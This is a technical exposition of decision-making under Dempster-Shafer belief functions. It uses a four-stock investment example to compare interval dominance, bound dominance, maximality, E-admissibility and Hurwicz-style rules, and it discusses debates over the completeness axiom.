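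Denœux points out that payoffs can also be vague, when the decision-maker knows the state but not exactly what the option will yield in it. The formulas still work if the decision-maker takes the worst and best payoffs over every possibility that the focal set and the vague description leave open.

### Four stocks

In Denœux's main example, an investor chooses among stocks whose payoffs depend on three economic scenarios. Stocks f₂ and f₄ are the X and Y that the Bayesian investor compared earlier. A fifth stock pays 35, 20 and 23, which is never more than f₁ pays and sometimes less, so the investor can drop it without considering the evidence.

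The evidence puts a mass of 0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on the set {1, 2}, 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on the whole frame. This gives belief intervals of [0.4, 0.9] for scenario 1, [0, 0.5] for scenario 2 and [0.1, 0.4] for scenario 3. The equal probabilities of 1/3 in the earlier example are incompatible with this evidence, because scenario 1 now has a belief of 0.4, which is greater than 1/3.

For f₁, the worst payoff is 37 in {1}, 25 in {1, 2}, 23 in {3} and 23 in the whole frame. The best payoffs are 37, 37, 23 and 37. So

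Lower EU(f₁) = 0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 23 = 29.0

Upper EU(f₁) = 0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 37 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 37 = 35.6

The other stocks work the same way:

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lower and upper expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 37 | 25 | 23 | [29.0, 35.6] |
| f₂ | 49 | 70 | 2 | [30.2, 54.8] |
| f₃ | 4 | 96 | 1 | [2.8, 49.7] |
| f₄ | 22 | 76 | 25 | [22.3, 49.3] |

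The same evidence gives f₁ an interval 6.6 wide and f₃ one 46.9 wide, because the payoffs of f₁ are much closer together.

If two intervals do not overlap, the option with the higher interval is better under every compatible probability. All the intervals in the table overlap one another, so no pair of stocks can be ranked this way. Tests that compare two options directly can still rank some overlapping pairs, but not f₁ and f₄.

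### A pair that the evidence cannot rank

The interval for f₁ lies inside the interval for f₄. Stock f₁ is the safer purchase, while f₄ does worse than f₁ in scenario 1 but very well in scenario 2.

To compare the stocks, we can list every way of assigning each mass entirely to one scenario in its focal set. The masses on single scenarios stay where they are. The 0.2 can go to scenario 1 or 2, and the 0.3 can go to any of the three, which makes six distributions. Every other compatible probability is a weighted average of these six, so if one stock were better under all of them, it would be better under every compatible probability.

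| The 0.2 goes to | The 0.3 goes to | Probabilities of scenarios 1, 2, 3 | f₁ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 32.0 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 31.4 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 29.6 | 49.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 29.0 | 34.0 |

The smallest and largest numbers in each of the last two columns are the ends of that stock's interval, as the theorem requires. A Bayesian with the probabilities in the top row prefers f₁ by 13.3. One with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 prefers f₄ by 19.7. Both distributions are compatible with the evidence, so neither Bayesian can cite it as a reason to call the other mistaken.

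The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a set of probability distributions to a committee with one member per distribution. The committee has a ranking when its members agree, but here some would buy f₁ and others f₄.

The two stocks are also far from tied. If the seller of f₁ added 19 to its payoff in every scenario, f₄ would still be better by 0.7 under the distribution that favours it most. If the seller subtracted 13 instead, f₁ would still be better under the distribution in the top row. Only adding more than 19.7 or subtracting more than 13.3 would produce a ranking.

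The table also shows what the investor would need to know. Stock f₁ is better whenever

66 × (probability of scenario 2) + 17 × (probability of scenario 3) is less than 15.

Scenario 3 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, so f₁ is better if scenario 2 has a probability below about 0.12, and f₄ is better if it is above about 0.20. Between those values, the better option depends on the probability of scenario 3. The evidence doesn't determine which option is better because it is consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.5 for scenario 2.

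### When the mass function causes the problem

Sometimes two options are incomparable only because a mass function has lost part of what the decision-maker knows. Levi (1981), in *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer*, describes a coin that has a chance of either 0.4 or 0.6 of landing heads, and nobody knows which. A ticket paying 100 on heads is worth [40, 60]. The probability that the coin lands on its likelier side is exactly 0.6 in either case.

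Levi points out that if Dempster's formalism leaves the type of coin completely open and gives "lands on its likelier side" exactly 0.6, it can't also give both heads and tails a lower bound of 0.4. One mass function consistent with the 0.6 puts 0.6 on the set {0.6 coin and heads, 0.4 coin and tails} and 0.4 on the set of the other two combinations. Each set contains a case of heads and a case of tails, so the interval is [0, 1] for heads and [0, 100] for the ticket's value.

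The ticket then seems incomparable with a sure 30, although it is worth at least 40 with either coin. The remedy is to keep the set of probabilities itself, as in Pearl's example of three possibilities, each with probability at most 1/2. The four stocks do not raise this problem if the investor knows only the masses.

### Where completeness enters the axioms

A Bayesian never faces incomparable options, because her single distribution gives each option a single number. The usual argument that a rational person should have a single distribution relies on axioms about preference, and one of them, *completeness*, already excludes incomparable options. It requires that for any two options, a person ranks at least one at least as high as the other, which allows ties.

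John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic axioms for *lotteries*, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. In Denœux's summary there are three:

- The ranking is complete and transitive. Transitivity means that if P ranks at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, then P ranks at least as high as R.
- The ranking is continuous. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse.
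- Mixing both of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

A person's ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function that ranks lotteries by expected utility.

Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, give a version of the proof that assumes completeness twice, once for outcomes and once for lotteries. The person first ranks the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she then names a chance u that makes her indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with chance u and the worst otherwise. Replacing every outcome with its equivalent lottery and multiplying out the chances reduces any lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome. She prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

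To find a break-even chance for the ticket on A, we can compare it with a lottery that pays 100 with a known chance u. She prefers the ticket when u is 0.3 and the lottery when u is 0.8. If her ranking is complete and continuous, she must switch at one value, say 0.55, and she then values the ticket as if A had a probability of 0.55. Someone who relies on the interval [0.4, 0.7] has no such switching point, because the ticket and the lottery are incomparable for every u strictly between 0.4 and 0.7.

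Leonard Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among *acts*, which are options whose payoffs depend on the state of the world, so he doesn't need to start from known probabilities. His first axiom requires a complete and transitive ranking of all acts. A person counts proposition A as at least as probable as proposition B if she ranks an act that pays a prize when A is true at least as high as one that pays the same prize when B is true. Since she can rank any two acts, she can also rank any two propositions by probability, and Savage's other axioms allow this ranking to be represented by numerical probabilities.

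These theorems assume, rather than prove, that a rational person can compare every pair of options. They then show what form her preferences must take.

Denœux and Shenoy adapt the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to belief functions without requiring completeness, and they obtain a utility interval for each option and a partial ranking. Each interval lies within the range from the option's lower to its upper expected utility. The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray also used belief functions but kept completeness. His approach requires the decision-maker to give a single value to every *set* of outcomes, and the masses do not determine that value.

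### Must a theory of belief always guide action?

Several Bayesians regard an incomparable pair of options as a failure of the theory that produced it. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued for many years that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He wrote in *The philosophy of statistics* (2000) that inference is only of value if it can be used. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he issued the challenge that probability can do better anything that belief functions or other rival methods can do.

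Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) dismisses the rivals to probability as unnecessary. He considers a theory of uncertainty useless unless it explains how to turn evidence into a measure of uncertainty and how to use that measure to make decisions. He therefore asks whether any new distinction, such as Shafer's between uncertainty and ignorance, would ever change what someone does.

Cheeseman's example is a black box that produces a string of digits. Before seeing any, an observer gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.1. After 10,000 digits, with each digit appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, she still gives it 0.1. She now expects further digits to change this probability very little, and she can record this as a standard deviation, which was large at first and is now about 0.003. But if she has to bet on the next digit and cannot get more evidence, she needs only the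 0.1. He compares this to mechanics, where a point mass at the centre of gravity can stand in for a complicated body.

Lindley (1981), in *Reply to Shafer*, makes a similar argument with two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in one urn are red. The proportion p of red balls in the other is unknown, with a probability distribution that averages 1/2. A prize for drawing red has a probability of 1/2 with either urn, so Lindley concludes that the strength of the evidence is irrelevant to the bet. It becomes relevant if the prize is for drawing two balls of the same colour. A Bayesian can then calculate, without using intervals, that the probability is 1/2 for the known urn and 1/2 plus twice the variance of p for the other, which is 2/3 if every value of p is equally likely.

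Both arguments are correct for someone who has a distribution over the unknown proportion. A person whose evidence gives only the interval [0.4, 0.7] has no such distribution. Different distributions over the interval can have different averages, so the interval alone doesn't determine a single value to use in its place.

Many decisions require definite probabilities even when the information is poor. To fill this gap, Cheeseman recommends the principle of *maximum entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts permit. One objection is that "evenly" depends on how we list the possibilities. He replies with the example of a ship lost in the Atlantic. If we know nothing else, equal areas of sea should have equal probabilities. But if the ship has since obeyed an order to move to a certain latitude, and interference scrambled the number, it makes sense to give each latitude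 the same probability.

In the ship example, facts about the sea and the order determine which possibilities to treat alike. The investor has no comparable facts about the three economic scenarios. She can make their probabilities as even as the evidence permits, but that is her own decision. Cheeseman himself says that finding suitable starting probabilities in complex cases requires careful analysis.

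Lindley also has an argument that does not begin with a distribution. Suppose someone states a number a for a proposition and receives a penalty of (1 − a)² if it is true and a² if it is false. If her interval for A is [0.4, 0.7], her belief is 0.4 in A and 0.3 in not-A. Stating these numbers gives her a total penalty of 0.45 if A is true and 0.65 if A is false. Stating 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, would lower the total to 0.405 if A is true and 0.605 if A is false.

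This is a good reason not to use degrees of belief as forecasts. But the penalty scores each number by how close it is to 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood, whereas Shafer's numbers measure support. The argument also doesn't single out 0.55, because any probability for A between about 0.53 and 0.57 does better than the stated beliefs whether or not A is true. A different penalty could give a different range.

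Lindley argues more broadly that we can understand a degree of belief only through behaviour. Intervals do affect behaviour, since someone with the interval [0.4, 0.7] takes the ticket over a sure 30 but prefers a sure 75 to the ticket. Lindley wants a theory that also covers the choice between the ticket and a sure 55.

If she has to choose between them, she will pick one, but her choice need not reveal a ranking. Suppose she takes the 55 today and, with the same evidence, takes the ticket over 56 tomorrow. She has contradicted herself if both choices express a complete ranking, but not if she could not rank the options and just picked one each time. Whether picking this way can cost her money over a series of choices is a separate dispute. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defends imprecise probabilities against such an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga.

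### Is completeness a demand of reason?

The economist Robert Aumann took the opposite view of the completeness axiom, calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the utility axioms. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for people who cannot compare every pair of options. Like the other axioms, completeness describes real people inaccurately, but Aumann also found it hard to accept as an ideal. A choice may be too complex for someone to have a clear view of it, or so hypothetical that she will never face it. Or she may prefer cocoa to a gamble that probably yields coffee and possibly tea, and prefer the gamble when the odds are reversed, yet be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

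In Aumann's theory, a utility function still exists and gives a preferred option the higher utility, but an option with higher utility is not necessarily preferred. Several different utility functions can also fit the same person's preferences. One of the theorems was false as first stated. Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, corrected it by adding conditions, still without assuming completeness.

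Aumann's cocoa drinker is unsure of her tastes though she knows the chances, whereas the investor knows exactly what she wants but lacks evidence about the scenarios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats these as two separate challenges to expected utility theory, one from goods that resist comparison and one from imprecise probabilities. Aumann's example therefore weakens the general claim that rationality requires complete preferences, but a defence of the investor must address the missing evidence.

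Isaac Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) distinguishes two reasons why someone might use a set of distributions. "Strict Bayesians" hold that a person's probability judgement is a definite number, even if she can state it only roughly. "Quasi-Bayesians" allow the judgement itself to be indeterminate. If the strict Bayesians are right, the investor's trouble is that she does not know exactly what her own probability judgement is, and more reflection might resolve it.

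Levi denies that this is always so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes him as saying that refusing to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary on the evidence. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, adds that reflection cannot make up for a lack of information. In the stock example, thinking harder about the masses will not shift the 0.3 assigned to the whole frame to smaller sets.

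This defence does not depend on Shafer's theory, because a set of probability distributions also produces incomparable options. Levi rejects the theory, objecting in particular that Dempster's rule can assign support to a proposition and its negation at once. In an example from Shafer's book, a friend's alibi supports a defendant's innocence to degree 0.1, and circumstantial evidence supports guilt to degree 0.9. Combining them with the rule gives support of about 0.01 for innocence and 0.89 for guilt. Levi agrees that part of the evidence points each way, but denies that the total evidence should therefore support both.

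Strict Bayesians and quasi-Bayesians disagree less about action than this suggests. According to Levi, both require a person to choose an option with the highest expected utility under some distribution, but only quasi-Bayesians allow that distribution to vary. An investor who buys f₁ therefore acts like someone with a low probability for scenario 2, and a strict Bayesian can fairly ask why she does not adopt that probability and use it consistently. She could reply that she had to buy something, so her purchase is no evidence about the economy.

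Lindley and Cheeseman are right that the interval alone is not enough to make every decision. Loui (1985), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, accepts that under his own method, which uses interval probabilities, sometimes "no decision is mandated". But Lindley and Cheeseman's arguments do not show that the evidence contains the missing number. Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, observes that when there is too little information, no theory can prescribe an action without further assumptions. The Bayesian also makes a further assumption by choosing one distribution from the many that fit the evidence. An investor who wants a definite answer about f₁ and f₄ must either judge how probable scenario 2 is or adopt a rule that does not require that judgement.

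## Finding which overlapping options can still be ranked

The investor could not rank f₁ and f₄, but she may still be able to rule out some stocks. When two stocks' intervals overlap, the intervals alone do not rank them, but the evidence may still do so. Four tests use that evidence in different ways. The first leaves all four stocks, the second leaves one, and the third and fourth both leave the same two.

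### Interval dominance

*Interval dominance* ranks option f at least as high as option g if

Lower EU(f) ≥ Upper EU(g).

We can eliminate an option if its upper expected utility is below the lower expected utility of another option. To find every such option, we only need to compare each upper value with the highest lower value. Among the stocks, the highest lower value is 30.2, for f₂. The smallest upper value is 35.6, for f₁, so we can't eliminate any of them.

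The test takes little computation. With n options, it needs n lower values and n upper values, which the formulas for focal sets give directly. For sets of probabilities that do not come from a mass function, each value can require a *linear program*, a standard computer method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, count 2n − 1 of these programs rather than 2n, because the option with the highest lower value always survives and the test doesn't need its upper value.

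In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley traces the idea to Henry Kyburg, whose version picked an option only if its lower value was at least as high as the upper value of every rival. None of the four stocks meets that standard, so the investor couldn't use Kyburg's version to choose one. Using the comparison to eliminate options instead always leaves at least one.

If f dominates g in this way, f does at least as well as g even when we value f with the compatible probability that is worst for f and g with the one that is best for g. Denœux thinks the test leaves too many options because these two probabilities can differ. The stocks depend on the same economy, which cannot have two different probabilities for scenario 2 at once.

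Interval dominance can miss a ranking when both options are uncertain. It doesn't miss one when either option is a sure amount, because a sure amount has the same value under every probability. The ticket worth [40, 70] and the sure 55 are therefore incomparable.

### Interval bound dominance

*Interval bound dominance* compares the lower values with each other and the upper values with each other. It ranks f at least as high as g if

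Lower EU(f) ≥ Lower EU(g) and Upper EU(f) ≥ Upper EU(g).

The interval for f₂ is [30.2, 54.8]. Both ends are higher than those of any other stock, so only f₂ remains. If f₂ were not for sale, the test would eliminate none of the other three stocks, because for any two of them, one interval lies inside the other.

The test again requires computing 2n expected utilities. Its justification is a rule that scores an option by a weighted average of its lower and upper values, with the pessimism index as the weight on the lower one. Denœux points out that f passes the test against g exactly when f scores at least as high as g for every pessimism index. The test therefore suits someone who accepts this scoring rule but has no idea how pessimistic to be.

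Without the scoring rule, bound dominance is hard to defend. Suppose a person knows nothing about A and can have either a ticket that pays 100 if A is true or one that pays 101 if A is false. The tickets' expected values range over [0, 100] and [0, 101], so the second ranks higher under bound dominance. But the evidence doesn't rule out a probability of 0.9 for A, which would make the first ticket worth 90 and the second only 10.1.

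### Maximality

Walley's *maximality* test compares two options under one probability at a time. Option f is better than g if f has a higher expected utility under every compatible probability, and an option is *maximal* if no other single option is better than it.

To apply the test, we work with the difference between the two payoffs:

Lower EU(f − g) = the sum of m(A) × (the smallest value of f's payoff minus g's payoff in A) over all focal sets A

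If this number is above 0, f is better than g. Stock f₂ pays 27 more than f₄ in scenario 1, 6 less in scenario 2 and 23 less in scenario 3. The smallest difference is 27 in {1}, −6 in {1, 2}, −23 in {3} and −23 in the whole frame. So

Lower EU(f₂ − f₄) = 0.4 × 27 + 0.2 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−23) + 0.3 × (−23) = 0.4.

Stock f₂ is therefore better than f₄ by at least 0.4 under every compatible probability, although their intervals, [30.2, 54.8] and [22.3, 49.3], overlap for most of their length. The six distributions that put each mass entirely on one scenario show why:

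| Probabilities of scenarios 1, 2, 3 | f₁ | f₂ | f₄ | f₂ − f₄ | f₂ − f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 35.6 | 44.3 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 32.0 | 50.6 | 38.5 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 7.0 | −1.2 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 33.2 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 29.6 | 54.8 | 49.3 | 5.5 | 25.2 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 29.0 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

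Stock f₄ reaches its highest value, 49.3, only when scenario 2 has a probability of 0.5, and f₂ is then worth 54.8. Stock f₂ falls to its lowest value, 30.2, only when scenario 2 has a probability of 0, and f₄ is then worth 23.2. The intervals overlap because f₄'s highest value is above f₂'s lowest, but these two values never occur together.

The same calculation shows that f₂ is better than f₃ by at least 5.1. Stock f₁ is not ruled out, because f₂ can be worth 1.2 less than f₁. The maximal stocks are therefore f₁ and f₂.

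The margin of 0.4 over f₄ is thin. If the investor had moved 0.01 of mass from scenario 1 to scenario 3, the margin would have fallen to −0.1 and the two stocks would be incomparable. Her ranking of f₂ above f₃ is much safer. Since masses usually rest on judgement, she should look at the size of a margin as well as its sign.

Walley justifies the test with buying prices. A positive value for f₂ − f₄ means a person would pay to exchange f₄ for f₂. Denœux adds a justification that does not require an unknown probability. Suppose one person buys f₂ and another buys f₄. Even if we resolve every focal set in the way that most favours the buyer of f₄, the buyer of f₂ still has the higher expected payoff.

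Bradley instead treats the distributions as members of a committee, and argues that a choice should respect their unanimous preferences. Every member prefers f₂ to f₄, so the committee can discard f₄ without settling its disagreements about the economy.

Maximality takes more computation than the tests that use only the ends of the intervals. It requires a lower expected difference for every ordered pair of options, which means n² − n calculations for n options. Four stocks require 12 calculations. A hundred would require 9,900, compared with 200 for interval dominance.

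### Why bound dominance loses f₁

Bound dominance eliminated f₁ because its lower and upper values are both below those of f₂. But the two lower values come from different probability distributions. Stock f₁ has its lower value of 29.0 when the scenarios have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and f₂ has its lower value of 30.2 when they have probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Under the second distribution, f₁ is worth 31.4, which is more than f₂. Bound dominance therefore ranks f₂ above f₁ when the evidence doesn't support that ranking, whereas interval dominance missed the valid ranking of f₂ above f₄.

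The case for f₁ is narrow, however. From the payoffs, f₁ beats f₂ only if

(probability of scenario 3) − (probability of scenario 2) is greater than 12/33, or about 0.36.

The evidence allows a gap of at most 0.4. The required gap can be reached only if nearly all of the 0.3 on the whole frame goes to scenario 3 and almost none of the mass on {1, 2} goes to scenario 2. Even then, f₁ would be ahead by at most 1.2, whereas f₂ can be ahead by as much as 25.2.

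Many investors would reasonably buy f₂ on these figures, but they would have to judge how seriously to treat the few probabilities that favour f₁, and the masses don't determine that. An investor who ranks the options by bound dominance makes this judgement implicitly.

### E-admissibility

An option passes Isaac Levi's test of *E-admissibility* (the E stands for "expectation") if, under at least one compatible probability, its expected utility is at least as high as that of every rival. The options that pass are exactly those a Bayesian could choose without contradicting the evidence.

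At probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, f₁ is worth 31.4, more than f₂ (30.2), f₃ (2.8) or f₄ (23.2), so it is E-admissible. (The printed solution to Denœux's example gives these probabilities as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a misprint, since they sum to only 0.9.) Stock f₂ is also E-admissible because it is the best of the four under each of the other five distributions in the table. Stocks f₃ and f₄ are not, because f₂ always beats them. The test therefore leaves f₁ and f₂, the same pair that maximality leaves.

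For longer lists, a computer can search for a suitable probability by solving one linear program per option. For each rival, the *shortfall* is the amount by which the option being tested falls below that rival, or 0 if it doesn't. The program divides each mass among the members of its focal set in the way that makes the sum of the shortfalls smallest. If that sum is 0, the option is E-admissible.

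Checking only the extreme distributions can miss E-admissible options. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, a second pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The second bet is best at 0.28 and the first is best at 0.70. The third is best for every probability between 0.4 and 2/3, so it is E-admissible even though it is not best at either extreme.

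### A sure payoff that is never best

With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show how adding a third option can make them disagree. Their example uses probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, but it also works under complete ignorance.

Suppose a person knows nothing about A and can choose among a bet that pays 1 if A is true, a bet that pays 1 if A is false, and a sure 0.4. If p is the probability of A, these options are worth p, 1 − p and 0.4. The sure 0.4 is worth more than the bet on A when p is below 0.4, and more than the bet on not-A when p is above 0.6. Neither bet is better than the sure 0.4 under every probability, so the sure 0.4 is maximal.

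The sure 0.4 is never the best of the three, however, because one of the bets is worth at least 0.5 whatever p is. It therefore fails Levi's test. In terms of the committee, maximality removes an option only when every member prefers the same rival, while E-admissibility also removes it when every member prefers some rival but they disagree about which one.

One argument for rejecting the sure 0.4 uses a fair coin. The person tosses it and takes the bet on A if it lands heads and the bet on not-A if it lands tails. Before the toss, this plan is worth 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p, so it beats the sure 0.4 by 0.1. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane explain in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that this is an instance of a general theorem. If an option is not best under any probability, some random mixture of the other options does better in every state.

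Schervish and colleagues prove a similar result for cases where the evidence excludes some probabilities. If the set of remaining probabilities includes its boundary, every option that is not E-admissible loses to some mixture of the E-admissible options. The probabilities compatible with a mass function always form such a set, so maximality and E-admissibility leave the same options when the chooser can mix them freely.

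Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane adopt an axiom that any option that would be unacceptable if mixtures were available is also unacceptable without them. Maximality violates this axiom. Bradley, who favours maximality over E-admissibility, finds the axiom odd. He questions why it should matter to someone choosing from a particular list that an option would fail on a longer one.

E-admissibility has its own awkward feature, which is that the sure 0.4 is acceptable beside either bet alone but not beside both. Bradley describes a diner who would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken. It seems natural that steak should remain acceptable when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility depends on the whole list of options, so we cannot work out which ones are acceptable by comparing them in pairs.

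The coin argument is convincing when the person can randomise and is willing to commit to the result. Commitment matters because, once the coin has landed, she holds a single bet worth anything from 0 to 1, which is again incomparable with the sure 0.4. If she may swap at that point, the advantage of 0.1 is no longer guaranteed. An investor can often avoid the coin toss by putting half her money into each of two stocks. But when someone can neither split nor randomise, no option on her list plainly beats the sure 0.4, so maximality correctly keeps it.

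### Using the tests together

Troffaes's full example has six bets on the coin, and each of the four tests gives a different result. The probability of heads is again between 0.28 and 0.70, which corresponds to a mass of 0.28 on heads, 0.30 on tails and 0.42 on the set of both.

| Bet | Pays on heads, tails | Interval | Interval dominance | Bound dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
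| 1 | 4, 0 | [1.12, 2.80] | keeps | drops | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 0, 4 | [1.20, 2.88] | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 3, 2 | [2.28, 2.70] | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | 0.5, 3 | [1.25, 2.30] | drops | drops | drops | drops |
| 5 | 2.35, 2.35 | [2.35, 2.35] | keeps | keeps | keeps | drops |
| 6 | 4.1, −0.3 | [0.93, 2.78] | keeps | drops | drops | drops |

Bet 6 resembles f₄. Its interval overlaps bet 1's almost completely, but bet 1 is better by at least 0.02 under every compatible probability. Bet 5 resembles the sure 0.4 and is never best. Someone who takes bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% can expect 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

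Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance, provided we first remove any option that never pays more than some rival and sometimes pays less. Every option that bound dominance keeps is also maximal, since an option that is better than another under every probability has higher lower and upper values. But bound dominance can't be ordered against E-admissibility, because it drops bet 1, which is best whenever the probability of heads is above 2/3, and keeps bet 5, which is never best.

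Troffaes recommends starting with interval dominance because it takes little computation and never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep. Removing bet 4 cuts the ordered pairs to compare from 30 to 20. The decision-maker can then test the remaining options for maximality and, if she accepts the argument for mixing, check each maximal option for E-admissibility. She can skip bound dominance unless she also accepts the scoring rule behind it.

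### What the remaining options tell the chooser

The investor has eliminated f₃ and f₄, but the remaining options, f₁ and f₂, aren't necessarily equally good. Bradley distinguishes a strong reading of the test, on which all the surviving options are tied for best, from a weak reading, on which the test shows only that the others should be rejected. He illustrates the weak reading with a vegetarian who rejects every dish with meat in it but may still like some of the remaining dishes more than others.

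The weak reading is right here because adding 1 to f₁ in every scenario would still not make it better than f₂.

The remaining set shows the investor where the disagreement lies, so she only has to study the gap between the probabilities of scenarios 3 and 2, not everything that affects the four stocks. f₁ is the better choice only if that gap is above about 0.36. If she has a reason to think it is smaller, she can buy f₂.

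The tests also differ in whether an eliminated option can return. Troffaes observes that if the range of compatible probabilities narrows, the sets left by interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can shrink but never grow. The investor can therefore ignore f₄ as long as new evidence only narrows the range. An option eliminated by bound dominance, however, can return. If she learned that the probabilities were exactly 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the stock it had eliminated would be the best one. If new evidence conflicts with the old, as when Sally denied that a limb had fallen, the new probabilities may lie outside the old range, and any test must be rerun on the full list.

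When several options remain, a person who must act needs another rule. Levi treats E-admissibility as only the first stage of a choice and then applies other considerations, such as how secure each surviving option is. In a recent model of elections, the rule is to keep the current choice. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, study voters who have seen an unreliable poll and may switch to a candidate with a better chance of winning. The model represents the possible vote totals with a belief function. Three of its four decision rules use the lower expected gain from switching, and two of those three also use the upper expected gain.

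Under their cautious rule, a voter switches only if the lower expected gain is at least 0 and the upper one is above 0. In one of their examples, three voters choose among candidates a, b and c, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. The second voter likes b best, then c, then a, and knows that the third voter will choose c. Based on her evidence about the first voter, she assigns a mass of 0.5 to {a} and 0.5 to {a, b}.

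If the first voter chooses a, each candidate has one vote and a wins the tie. The second voter could then make c win by switching from b to c, a gain of 1. If the first voter chooses b, b is already winning, and switching would make c win, a loss of 1. The lower expected gain from switching is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 and the upper is 1, so she switches. With masses of 0.4 and 0.6, the interval would be [−0.2, 1], and under the cautious rule she would stay with b.

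Surugue and Destercke prove that voters who follow this rule eventually stop switching, provided that their masses decrease with distance from the poll result. This is an advantage of keeping the current choice when the evidence is inconclusive, but the rule does not rank the two ballots. Two voters with the same tastes and evidence can vote differently because they started with different candidates. Likewise, the expected gain from exchanging f₁ for f₂ runs from −1.2 to 25.2, so an investor who followed the cautious rule would keep whichever of the two she already owned. If she owned f₄, she would exchange it for f₂ under the same rule.

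## Choosing by an attitude to ambiguity

If an investor can buy only f₁ or f₄, maximality and E-admissibility do not rank them, and the rule of keeping the current stock does not help if she owns neither. Other rules rank every pair of options, but they require a decision about how much weight to give the worst and best payoffs in each focal set, which the evidence does not determine.

### Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule

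The most cautious of these rules, *maximin*, ranks options by their lower expected utility and favours f₁ by 29.0 to 22.3. The most optimistic, *maximax*, ranks them by their upper expected utility and favours f₄ by 49.3 to 35.6. Both began as rules for complete ignorance. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin as choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest. With a belief function, maximin takes the worst payoff only within each focal set, so the decision-maker still uses whatever the evidence establishes.

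Economists usually compute the lower expected utility as a *Choquet integral*. They start with the worst payoff and add each increase to the next-higher payoff, multiplied by the belief that the option will pay at least that higher amount. For f₁ this gives 23 + 2 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.4 = 29.0, because the belief in scenario 1 or 2 is 0.6 and the belief in scenario 1 is 0.4.

Maximin is still in use. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) studies people who must agree how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture before they know what it will yield. Each person may have a different mass function, and each ranks contracts by the Choquet integral. A group blocks a contract if it could write one for itself that all its members prefer. Because each person's ranking is complete, the model doesn't have to specify what people do when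 they cannot compare two contracts.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the two extremes, again for complete ignorance. Its generalisation to belief functions uses a *pessimism index* α between 0 and 1:

Score(f) = α × Lower EU(f) + (1 − α) × Upper EU(f)

Maximin is the case α = 1 and maximax is the case α = 0.

| α | Score of f₁ | Score of f₄ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6 | 49.3 | f₄ |
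| 0.5 | 32.3 | 35.8 | f₄ |
| 0.67 | 31.2 | 31.2 | about equal |
| 0.8 | 30.3 | 27.7 | f₁ |
| 1 | 29.0 | 22.3 | f₁ |

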